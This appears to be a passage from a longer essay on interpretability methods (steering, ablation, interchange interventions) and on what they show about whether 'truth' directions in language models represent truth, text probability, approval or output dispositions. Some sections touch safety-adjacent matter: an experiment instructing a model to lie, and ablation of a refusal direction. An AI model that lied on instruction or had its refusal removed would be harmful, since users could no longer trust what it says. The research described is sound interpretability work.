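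Steering tests the effects of an internal state, while causal theories of content are concerned with its causes. Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm makes everyone leave the building, but we don't learn from this whether smoke, steam or burnt toast normally sets the alarm off. Similarly, we can't learn from steering what normally activates the truth feature. Steering does show whether the network uses the feature at all, which a probe can't show because it can read a property that later layers don't use.

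### Making a model call false statements true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) steered two Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models are outdated, but the design is still a good example of what steering can establish.

To decide where to steer, they first gave the 13-billion-parameter model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". The model's verdict changed when the copied activation was over the city's name, over the end of the statement, or at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They chose to steer at the end of the statement, where the activations could carry information about the whole statement.

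They then found directions in two ways. One is the mean difference, μ⁺ − μ⁻, which is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. The other is the weight vector of a logistic regression probe. They scaled each direction so that adding it to μ⁻ would give the same output from its own probe as μ⁺.

To test a direction, they gave the model two statements about Spanish vocabulary with correct labels, then a third statement followed by the words "This statement is:". They measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The normalised indirect effect of steering false statements is

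(D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

Suppose D averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the false ones to 0.5. The effect is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The same calculation works in reverse for true statements steered towards falsehood.

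| Text used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
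| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A direction found with statements about cities controlled the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, so it isn't specific to geography. The researchers also collected the activations used to find it without asking the model to judge the statements. This counts against the simplest output reading, because the model wasn't preparing to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" at that point.

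The two methods' effects differ partly because their edits differ in size. The logistic regression edit is the shortest one that produces the intended change in its probe's output, while the mean-difference edit covers the whole distance between the two averages, so it is always at least as long. We can't infer from a weaker effect alone that logistic regression found a worse direction.

### A direction fitted to probable text

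The last two rows of the table use text that is neither true nor false. Marks and Tegmark had a related model write 10,000 passages and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The mean difference between the likely and unlikely passages should have little to do with truth, yet adding it to false statements in the smaller model had an effect of 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the best truth direction.

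This result supports the text reading. If a direction for probable text can make a model call false statements true, then having this effect does not show that a direction represents truth. The choice of test statements makes the problem worse, because truth across the plain Spanish statements has a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that the larger model assigns to the text. A model could therefore give nearly the same verdicts using either. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this correlation may explain the result, but they list the strength of the effect among the questions they could not answer.

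The two methods also have very different effects for the same passages, 0.70 and 0.05. The longer edit may explain some of this gap. The mean difference may also contain components that a classifier doesn't need to tell likely text from unlikely text, such as one for whether a passage makes sense, and the model may use these components when it evaluates statements.

Negated statements are evidence against a narrow version of the text reading, in which the feature tracks how probable a statement's last words are. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the statement false. For negated Spanish statements, the correlation between truth and log probability is −0.89. Probes trained on the likely and unlikely passages did worse than chance on such datasets, while truth probes trained with negations did much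 better.

A broader text reading is still possible, in which the feature marks whether the training text supports the whole statement. Such a feature would also treat negations correctly, because hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in France, even though "France" is a probable continuation. The approval reading is still possible too, since Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people widely believe.

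A further experiment could separate truth from the probability of the last words by steering the model on negated Spanish statements, with correctly labelled negated examples in the prompt. The probable endings of these statements usually make them false, so a model that judged by probability would have to call probable statements false to match the examples. Raising a feature for probability should then push the model towards "FALSE", while raising a feature for truth should push it towards "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark measured the effects only on plain statements, where raising either feature should push the model towards "TRUE".

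### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no amount of evidence about a model's outputs can single out one steering vector as the right one. For a small edit, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

αJv,

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each output score changes when each number in the activation increases slightly. Some vectors v₀ may satisfy Jv₀ = 0. These make up the null space of J, and adding them has no effect on the output to this approximation. Because J(v + v₀) = Jv, steering with v + v₀ then has the same effect as steering with v.

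Steering vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect on the output. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, and raising either by 1 raises the score for "TRUE" by 1. Adding the vector (2, 0) raises the score by 2. Adding (−1, 1) doesn't change the score, because the two changes cancel. Adding (−1, 1) to (2, 0) once gives (1, 1), and adding it twice gives (0, 2). All three vectors raise the score by 2, although (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at right angles.

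If a measured truth and b measured how often people assert the statement, we could make the model output "TRUE" by raising either one, and we could not tell from the output which one we had raised. But J depends on the prompt. Suppose that on a different prompt only a affects the score.

| Edit to (a, b) | Change in score when a and b both count | Change in score when only a counts |
|---|---|---|
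| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The second prompt separates vectors that looked equivalent on the first. Venkatesh and Kurapath define equivalence as having the same effect on every prompt at every strength, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space for all prompts, which is a much stricter condition than Jv₀ = 0 on one prompt. They also describe conditions under which researchers could recover a unique direction. One is that they observe a trait in several settings where its accidental associations change. Others are that the vector has few non-zero entries, that the traits are statistically independent, or that the vectors at different layers are related in a known way.

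The size of the null space is also uncertain. An activation may contain about 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary about 50,000 tokens, so in principle every direction could affect some output. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that outputs vary in far fewer ways, which would leave many directions with almost no effect.

Another of their arguments applies to the whole network. We could multiply all the activations at one layer by an invertible matrix A and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change. The rewritten network would give the same outputs, and the vector Av would play the role that v played in the original. This resembles a global permutation, and it poses no difficulty for someone studying one fixed set of weights.

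### Whether the original vectors did anything

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on formality, politeness and humour in two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they averaged the difference in activations over 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message on the same topic. They then compared this vector, v, with a version that had a random component added at right angles to v. They scored the resulting texts automatically, using marker words, such as polite or rude ones, and stylistic features such as sentence length.

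The two sets of texts had nearly the same average scores. With ten random components per trait, the difference averaged 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, and researchers conventionally treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. However, this compares the steered texts only with each other, so two vectors that had no effect on the scores would also look equivalent.

Another of their results suggests that this is roughly what happened. They also steered with the random component alone, which scored between 96% and 101% as high as v. If the component lay in the null space, it should have had no effect by itself, so v, which scored about the same, had almost no effect on these scores either. The alternative is that random vectors make text as formal, polite and funny as vectors built for the purpose, which is hard to believe. The vectors may still have changed the probabilities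 of individual tokens in ways that the scoring program did not detect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath had also predicted that scores under the two vectors would be highly correlated. The correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41, so the two sets of scores were similar mostly in their averages.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) includes the control that this experiment needed. It reports steering Qwen2-7B-Instruct along a direction for correct answers on 617 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Random directions changed the error rate by 0.8 percentage points and directions at right angles to the learned one changed it by 0.3, so the paper attributes the effect of steering to the learned direction. These results fit the null-space argument better than Venkatesh and Kurapath's own results do. If a vector at right angles to v does almost nothing alone, adding it to v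 should leave v's effect almost unchanged. Their mathematical point is therefore plausible for truth directions, though their experiment adds little support for it.

### Several vectors, one content

A feature's content can be determinate even though many vectors have the same effect, just as the word "true" means the same in blue ink as in black. If adding v₀ changes nothing the later layers do, then no consumer of the feature distinguishes v from v + v₀, and a theory such as Millikan's gives us no reason to assign them different contents.

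Even if exactly one vector made a model output "TRUE", that would not settle whether the vector represented truth or what people accept. Philosophers disagree in the same way about what the frog's signal represents, although the frog has only one.

The two problems arise together when vectors with the same effect carry different information, as (2, 0) and (0, 2) do in the example. Researchers have to choose between vectors, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that directions specific to one subject steer a model better than general ones. If two vectors respond to different properties of statements, we can't tell which property the model ordinarily relies on by showing that both vectors make it say "TRUE".

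### Whether the network computes from the edited value

An edit can produce the right answer while putting the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, begin with a case in which an edit clearly changes the state the network works from. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models to read a series of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves.

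The researchers then changed the hidden bit in the activations, leaving the written text as it was, to test whether the model would apply the next move to the edited value. It did so 80% and 91% of the time in the two versions of the task, compared with about 2% after equally complex edits in random or orthogonal directions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's next state changed accordingly, so the edit had evidently supplied a value for the model to work with rather than the answer itself.

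Ordinary steering gave different results. Shih and colleagues built a vector for a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, from the average outputs of selected attention components on prompts with correct examples. They added it to prompts in which the translations were shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. For comparison, they copied in the activations the model produced at the same point when the examples were correct. Each figure in the table is the gain in the model's preference for the right answer, as a share of the gain from copying activations at the chosen layer and all later layers.

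| Edit | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activations at the chosen layer and every later layer | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The vectors that worked were much longer than the typical change in activation between the shuffled and the correct prompt, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. When scaled to the size of that natural change, they did almost nothing. The effect was specific to the task's direction in Llama but not in Qwen, where three other structured vectors of the same length worked even better than the one built for the task, with effects between 0.61 and 0.67.

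Shih and colleagues studied one task and one layer per model and chose them because steering worked well there. They also note that the natural state might be spread over several activations, which a copy at one layer would miss. Still, such a large edit is weak evidence about what a feature ordinarily does, just as forcing a fuel gauge's needle far past "full" would tell us little about how drivers respond to it.

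The size of the edit is less of a problem for Marks and Tegmark. Their mean-difference edit moves the average activation for false statements exactly to the average for true ones, so each edit has a natural size. But they applied it to every activation in a group, so the total change may be larger than any that occurs naturally.

The hidden-bit experiment suggests a better test for truth directions, in which negation takes the place of the next move. A researcher would raise the truth feature on "Madrid is in Portugal" and then ask the model whether that statement and its negation are true. If the model computes from the edited value, it should become more willing to call the statement true and less willing to call the negation true. If the edit merely favours the word "TRUE", both answers should shift towards "TRUE". Schouten and colleagues went some way towards this test by moving a premise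 along a truth direction. They measured whether a related statement also moved along that direction, not which word the model chose. Their results suggest that such directions help to carry information from the prompt into the model's inferences.

### Changing the answer or what lies behind it

On the output reading, the feature is only a disposition to answer "yes" or "true", and most steering experiments can't rule this out because they measure that answer. Shih and colleagues tried to separate an answer's meaning from the word used to give it by changing which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. But the steering vector's effect did not reverse when the labels changed, and part of it remained tied to the same literal word. These vectors were for tasks, not truth, but researchers could run the same test on a truth direction by using prompts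 that label true statements "FALSE", whereas Marks and Tegmark's examples always labeled them "TRUE".

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that a direction for true statements also affects judgements about logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. Qwen2.5-32B correctly labelled 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions, but only 67.5% of those with true conclusions.

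The researchers computed one direction from statements the models judged true or false and another from arguments the models judged valid or invalid. Adding either the truth or the validity direction could flip a model's verdict on the other property. A direction that meant "give the favourable answer" would explain both results.

A control experiment suggests that the truth and validity directions share something narrower than a general tendency to give favourable answers. The similarity between the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions from two other yes-or-no tasks, judging whether one term was more general than another and whether a request was harmless, had similarities to the validity direction of only about 0.1 and −0.15. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models conflate truth with validity.

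Their method still does not rule out the output reading. They took activations just before the model gave its verdict and grouped them by that verdict, so the directions were bound to contain information about the coming word. In Qwen2.5-32B, both directions worked almost perfectly in late layers and hardly at all in early ones, as one would expect if they acted mainly on the choice of answer. Marks and Tegmark's directions are less open to this objection because they come from an earlier point in the text.

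We can test the output reading more directly by changing an internal state while keeping the next output fixed. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial sequences of letters in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. A hidden Markov model generates each sequence by moving randomly between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next letter. An observer who sees only the letters can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is called the belief state.

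Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next letter but different ones for later letters. Suppose the probability of the letter F is 0.8 in state A, 0.5 in state B and 0.2 in state C, and the process almost never changes state. An observer who considers A and C equally likely gives F a probability of 0.5, as does an observer who is certain of B. If F then appears, the first observer considers A more likely and raises the probability of F for the next letter to 0.68, while the second keeps it at 0.5.

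Balcells and colleagues gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. Linear probes on the activations explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief states at the best layers. The researchers then edited the activations to change the belief state without changing the probabilities it implied for the next letter, which is possible for all but one family of processes. Edits in the second half of the network generally remained readable in later layers, but after earlier edits, the later layers tended to restore the original value. Random edits of the same size led to a different pattern. The results did not hold for the Gemma models.

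These models therefore contain information beyond a disposition to produce the next token, so the output reading does not hold for all internal features. A truth feature could still be an exception, since the experiment involved no statements that could be true or false. We also do not know whether the models used the extra information. Balcells and colleagues could read the edited value in later layers, but they leave open whether it affected predictions of later letters, where a difference in belief should have appeared.

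### Borrowing the meaning of "true"

The best argument that steering fixes the content of a truth feature relies on the meaning of the word "true", which English speakers have already settled. If a direction controls when a model applies that word, perhaps the direction has the word's meaning. The argument would avoid the difficulties of tracing the feature back to facts about Paris or to a history of rewards.

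The argument assumes that a model's words have their public meanings. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend this assumption by appealing to the history of words. Someone whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence from an article can still refer to him by name, because the name has the right history. The words in a model's training text have such histories too.

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replies that a word's history alone does not fix its reference. H2O is part of the history of the word "water", which helps explain why the word does not refer to the different liquid on Putnam's distant planet. But oxygen, which every sample of water contains, is also part of that history, so the history does not explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Kripke's account also requires each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker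 did, and Ostertag doubts that language models have such intentions. He accepts that the models' words could refer if the models do have them, or if reference does not require deferring to other speakers.

The oxygen problem also arises for the word "true." People accept nearly every statement they sincerely call true, including the false ones. So the history of the word's use could not by itself explain why "true" means true rather than accepted.

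Readers interpret a model's text as ordinary English, and there is no practical reason to doubt that "TRUE" on the screen means true. It is harder to infer the meaning of the internal state that controls the word, because a state can control the use of a word without having the same meaning. A pupil who wants good marks may say "true" whenever she expects her teacher to agree. Her word means true, but the thought that prompts it is about whether her teacher will agree. An actor playing a medieval astronomer says it is true that the Sun circles the Earth, and he says so because his character believes it.

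The pupil corresponds to the approval reading and the actor to the speaker reading. Raising the feature would make the model call a false statement true whether the feature represented what raters accept or what the simulated speaker believes. The word "true" keeps its public meaning in both cases, so we can't use that meaning to determine whether the feature represents approval, the speaker's beliefs or truth.

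Borrowing works better against the flipped reading, on which the feature marks falsehood. Adding Marks and Tegmark's direction makes the model say "TRUE" in prompts whose examples use the word correctly. On the flipped reading, the model would have to be calling a statement true because it takes the statement to be false. A model that systematically lied would do this, but nothing in the experiment would lead it to lie.

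Steering does not rule out the approval and speaker readings, which differ from the truth reading on which statements should have a high value. A researcher who steers the model sets the value by hand, bypassing the process that normally assigns it. The output therefore shows the effects of a high value without showing which statements normally produce one.

Steering also gives some support to the speaker reading. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a claim can move from the factual end of a direction to the non-factual end over the course of a conversation, or the reverse. This mainly happens to claims related to the conversation, while general knowledge usually stays where it was. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. The paper suggests that the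 model may be playing a role that the conversation calls for. If so, the direction's control over the word "true" depends on the role, and the meaning it supposedly borrows would have to come from only some uses of the word.

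## Ablation: removing the direction

Steering shows what a network does with a value that a researcher supplies. Ablation removes the value that the network computed for itself, so it tests whether the network was relying on that value. If h is an activation and v is a direction with length 1, ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

where h · v is how far h extends along v.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and v were (0.6, 0.8). A true statement produces the activation (10, 5), which extends 10 units along v, and a false one produces (7, 1), which extends 5 units. Subtracting 10v, or (6, 8), from the first leaves (4, −3). Subtracting 5v, or (3, 4), from the second also leaves (4, −3). Later layers now receive the same activation for both statements, so they process both in the same way. In a real model, the two activations would still differ in many other directions.

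### What a drop in performance shows

If a model judges statements less accurately after ablation, its accuracy depended on the removed component for that task, at that layer and on those statements. This does not show what the component represented. Similarly, if a driver starts running out of petrol after someone covers a gauge, the driver was relying on that gauge. But the gauge could have shown either the fuel left or the distance driven since the last fill, because losing either would have the same effect.

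The table gives the predicted effect of ablation, under each rival reading, on the model's willingness to call each statement true. The predictions assume that the edit leaves the component at a neutral value, halfway between its usual values for true and false statements, and that the model knows the facts about Napoleon and 91. They also assume that most texts call Napoleon short, few texts call 91 prime, and hurried raters would accept both claims.

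| Reading | "Paris is in France" | "Napoleon was unusually short for his time" | "91 is a prime number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Text reading | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Approval reading | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Output reading | Falls | Depends on the answer the model was about to give | Depends on the answer the model was about to give |

All four rows give the same prediction for Paris, as do the flipped and speaker readings, and the same would be true of any other plain, uncontroversial statement. An experiment that uses only such statements can therefore show that the network depends on the feature, but it can't support one reading over another.

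Any differences between the rows arise because the readings assign the feature different values before the edit. A probe could have measured those values without ablation, but ablation adds evidence that the network uses them.

### Zero is not always neutral

In the two-number example, the component was 10 for the true statement and 5 for the false one, so the neutral value is 7.5. Ablation sets the component to 0, which is further from the true statement's value than 5 is. A network that reads this component might then process both statements as false, instead of just losing the information about which one is true.

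Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such edits on one scale. Let a be the component's value on a statement, a′ its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with some value c gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − c) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 makes it neutral, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. For the true statement in the example, setting the component to zero gives a dose of 2 × 7.5 / (5 − 10) = −3, so this "removal" is a strong push towards falsehood. Ahmad and colleagues worked mainly with single neurons, but the same arithmetic applies to a direction. Setting the component to its average value instead of zero is roughly neutral overall, but not for every pair of statements.

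Erasing truth may also be ill-defined. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods of explaining models, tests concept erasure only on properties that can be absent, such as a symptom of a disease. It describes erasure as ill-defined for properties that switch between two states, such as a person's occupation. Truth seems closer to the second kind, since a false statement still has a truth value.

### Several directions that all work

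Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked whether a model has only one direction of this kind. They had five models answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, animals and chemical elements. They then trained a vector so that adding it would make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, ablating it would make the model answer "No" to true ones, and replies to unrelated instructions would stay almost unchanged. They ablated at every layer and every token so that later layers could not write the component back.

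They also trained sets of up to five such vectors at right angles to one another. Each set defines a cone, which contains every weighted sum of its vectors with no negative weights. They sampled 64 of these sums from each cone and measured how often an intervention turned a correct answer into an incorrect one.

| Model | 1 vector | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
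| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

If several perpendicular directions all control the answer, it is unclear which one is the vehicle. The vehicle might be the whole subspace, with each direction capturing part of it, or the directions might be separate vehicles with different contents, such as truth and familiarity, both required for the model to answer "Yes". Removing one direction changes the answer in either case, so ablation cannot distinguish between them. This problem goes beyond the non-uniqueness of steering vectors, because the competing directions may each carry information that the network needs.

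The evidence for several independent directions is weaker than it looks from the table. The percentages are averages over mixtures that typically contain a good deal of the first vector, so they don't show how well the other vectors work alone. Yu and colleagues also report that only the first vector in each cone resembled the mean difference between true and false statements, with similarities of up to about 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B. The others had similarities of around a billionth, whereas random vectors in a space of that size would typically have similarities of about 0.02. The training procedure therefore probably forced these vectors to be perpendicular to the mean difference.

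The study's design also favours the output reading, because training selected the vectors for their effect on the words "Yes" and "No". When the researchers let the models use their full vocabulary, they sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention. This suggests that the vectors do more than promote one English word, but they could still be creating a general disposition to agree or disagree.

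### Ablation when the model is told to lie

Instructing a model to answer wrongly should separate the truth from its output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B such instructions in *Decodability is Not Causality*. A truth direction at layer 20 still separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, although only about 40% of the model's answers were correct, so the direction did not just reflect the answer the model was about to give. Removing it changed 18.1% of the answers, while removing 16 random features changed 0.7%.

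The researchers also split the activations into thousands of simpler features and ablated 16 that lined up with the truth direction and strongly affected the output. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The output reading predicts this pattern, since removing a disposition to say "True" should produce more "False" answers. If the model instead represented whether a statement was true and then gave the opposite answer, its answers should have shifted towards "True" as more statements were represented as false.

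However, the model hardly followed its instructions. Before the ablation it answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so it may not have been reversing anything. The experiment would be more informative with a model that lied consistently.

### Detecting truth and using it

Concept erasure is a stricter form of ablation that chooses the projection so that no linear probe can recover the property afterwards. *The Confidence Manifold* combines erasure with steering and a search for a small subspace, and keeps their conclusions separate. The figures in the first two rows are for Qwen2-7B.

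| Method | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The error rate ranged from 0.61 at one extreme to 0.52 at the other | The direction affects the model's answers |
| Concept erasure | A classifier's score fell from 0.91 to 0.51 | The classifier needs the direction to detect correct answers |
| Learned subspace | Performance peaked at between one and five dimensions in five models | The information that the classifier uses fits in a few dimensions |

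After erasure, the researchers measured whether a classifier could still recognise correct answers, not whether the model answered worse, so the necessity the paper describes is for detection. Erasure also doesn't show how many dimensions the information occupies, because removing one well-chosen direction is enough in principle to hide any yes-or-no property from linear probes. The paper relies on distributed alignment search, an interchange method, to find the number of dimensions, but the researchers also scored this method with a classifier on stored activations.

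The questions again came from TruthfulQA. A direction that separates its popular misconceptions from correct answers is unlikely to represent popularity alone, but it may represent something specific to these questions, such as whether an answer sounds like a myth. The researchers' Qwen2-7B classifier, when trained on TruthfulQA, had an average score of only 0.66 on three other sets of questions. Training on several datasets together raised this to about 0.91.

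### When ablation changes nothing

A network may use a feature even if ablating the feature's direction has no effect, because it may hold the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The output stays the same if later layers use the second number, but performance collapses if they use the first, even though the information is still there. Concept erasure would remove the shared direction, (1, 1), leaving (0, 0).

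Jiang found the same redundancy in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a sequence has contained an odd number of 1s. When Jiang ablated a probe's direction, a new probe almost always recovered the original accuracy. On two of the tasks, removing one direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Jiang then removed directions one after another until new probes approached chance accuracy or 100 directions had been removed. This eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 4%, so the small effects of removing single directions had been misleading. These networks were not judging truth, but the redundancy is likely to be greater in larger models, which have more room for copies.

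Researchers may also have edited the wrong layer. In a pretrained model that Jiang fine-tuned to track nested brackets, a probe was most accurate at layer 23, but ablation there lowered performance by less than one percentage point. Ablation at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points. An experimenter who ablated only the layer with the best probe would have concluded that the model hardly used the information.

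Later layers can also compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model that was completing factual sentences. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's original answer, and other components that had been suppressing that answer did so less. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found such compensation across several model families when they ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to a normalisation step that rescales the activation, and doubted that a single mechanism could explain the rest.

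Ahmad and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, based on a task in which four models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Many later components already counteracted these neurons before any edit. As the researchers weakened the neurons' signal, this counteraction shrank in proportion, so the later components appeared to compensate for the edit when they were only counteracting less. Of 81 later components, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal instead.

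In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers set the main neuron to the value it takes on the opposite statement. The combined margin in favour of the correct answers fell from 7.78 to 3.67, but the remaining influences on the verdict were strong enough that the model still preferred the correct answers on average. Someone who counted only changed answers could easily have missed the neuron's importance.

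### Controls that would bear on content

Removing a random direction of equal size tests whether the damage is specific to the chosen direction. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) uses this control on 116 prompts that the model Minerva-7B answered correctly. Removing the direction for the correct answer's own token made that answer disappear in 99 cases, compared with 3 for a random direction. The paper presents this only as a check that its procedure works. A direction that merely promotes a word can pass the random-direction test, so passing it does not rule out the output reading.

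Restoring the removed component tests whether the damage came from losing that component or from a side effect of the edit. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) applies this test to a direction for refusing harmful requests. Restoring each prompt's original value reversed 95% of the effect, while restoring a random component reversed none of it. But restoring the value also restores whatever content it carries, so the test can't identify that content.

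The same researchers also refitted the direction using more naturally worded harmless requests. The effect of ablation shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, so part of the original effect may have depended on wording. A truth direction could similarly depend on how researchers wrote the false statements.

Ablation can directly test the direction's content only with statements on which the readings disagree. For example, a researcher could take a model that normally rejects "Napoleon was unusually short for his time" and set the component to its neutral value on that statement. If the model became more willing to accept the claim, the network had been using a low value on a popular falsehood, which would count against the text and approval readings. Yu and colleagues used only uncontroversial statements, and Ahmad and colleagues made their false statements by substituting another answer of the same type,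 so neither experiment could produce this evidence. Testing the output reading requires a different experiment, with questions that the model does not answer by saying "yes" or "true".

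## Interchange interventions and the choice of mapping

An interchange intervention replaces a value in the network with one that the same network computed on another input, whereas ablation removes the value. Researchers therefore don't have to guess which value is neutral or how large an edit should be. They can also use swaps to test a complete hypothesis about how a network reaches its answers. They write down a simple algorithm, decide which part of the network corresponds to each of its variables, and check whether swapping values has the same effect in both. If one variable records whether the statement is true, and every swap matches, the corresponding part of the network seems to play the role of truth. How much this establishes depends on how freely researchers may choose the correspondence.

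### An algorithm with a truth variable

The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a foundation for explaining what happens inside neural networks. It defines when a simple causal model, such as an algorithm with a few variables, correctly describes a complicated one, such as a network with millions of activations. We can edit the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. Or we can translate the edit first, make it in the algorithm, and run that. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both routes always give the same result:

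τ(network after edit e) = algorithm after edit ω(e),

where τ translates states of the network and ω translates edits.

Suppose a prompt gives an answer key and then a statement. Under the plain key, the model should answer A if the statement is true and B if it is false. Under the reversed key, it should do the opposite. The model might be following this algorithm:

1. Set T to "true" or "false", depending on the statement.
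2. Set K to "plain" or "reversed", depending on the key.
3. Answer A if T is true and K is plain, or if T is false and K is reversed. Otherwise answer B.

To test this, a researcher proposes that T corresponds to the component of the activation at the end of the statement along some direction. She runs the network on a source prompt and records this component, then runs it on a base prompt with the recorded component in place of the original. In the algorithm, she copies T from the source to the base and leaves K unchanged. She then compares the network's answer with the algorithm's.

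| Base prompt | Source prompt | Algorithm's answer after the swap | Source prompt's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", plain key | "Madrid is in Portugal", reversed key | B | A |
| "Paris is in France", reversed key | "Madrid is in Portugal", plain key | A | B |
| "Madrid is in Portugal", plain key | "Rome is in Italy", reversed key | A | B |
| "Paris is in France", plain key | "Rome is in Italy", reversed key | A | B |

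Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If their answers matched in three of these four rows, the network's score would be 75%.

The answer keys make this a good test of the output reading, because the two readings' predictions differ whenever the prompts use opposite keys. If the direction were only a disposition to give a particular answer, the swap would carry over the source prompt's answer, and the network would fail in every row.

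The experiment doesn't rule out the flipped reading. We could replace T with a variable F, "is the statement false?", and reverse the rule in step 3. The new algorithm makes the same prediction about every swap, so the network must get the same score on both algorithms. The experiment also doesn't rule out the text and approval readings, and neither does any other experiment that uses only uncontroversial statements.

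### Searching for the mapping

Researchers rarely know in advance which direction to swap, so distributed alignment search learns the mapping from examples. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced this technique, and *The Confidence Manifold* used it to look for a truth subspace.

The method rotates the activation space, which amounts to describing each activation with a new set of perpendicular axes. The researcher decides how many of the new axes will stand for T. If there is just one, v, with length 1, the swap replaces the base activation h with

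h′ = h + ((s − h) · v)v,

where s is the source activation. Suppose again that v is (0.6, 0.8) and that the base activation is (10, 5), which extends 10 units along v. If the source activation is (3, 4), which extends 5 units, the swap gives (7, 1). This has the source's 5 units along v, and it matches the base in the perpendicular direction.

To find v, the researcher generates many pairs of prompts and works out the algorithm's answer for each swap. Training then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the network gives those answers. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many axes to use. The method risks circularity, as Sofia did when she accepted an action as an intervention only if it had the result she expected. It selects a swap because the swap produces the predicted answers, so researchers have to score the swap on pairs they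 did not use in training.

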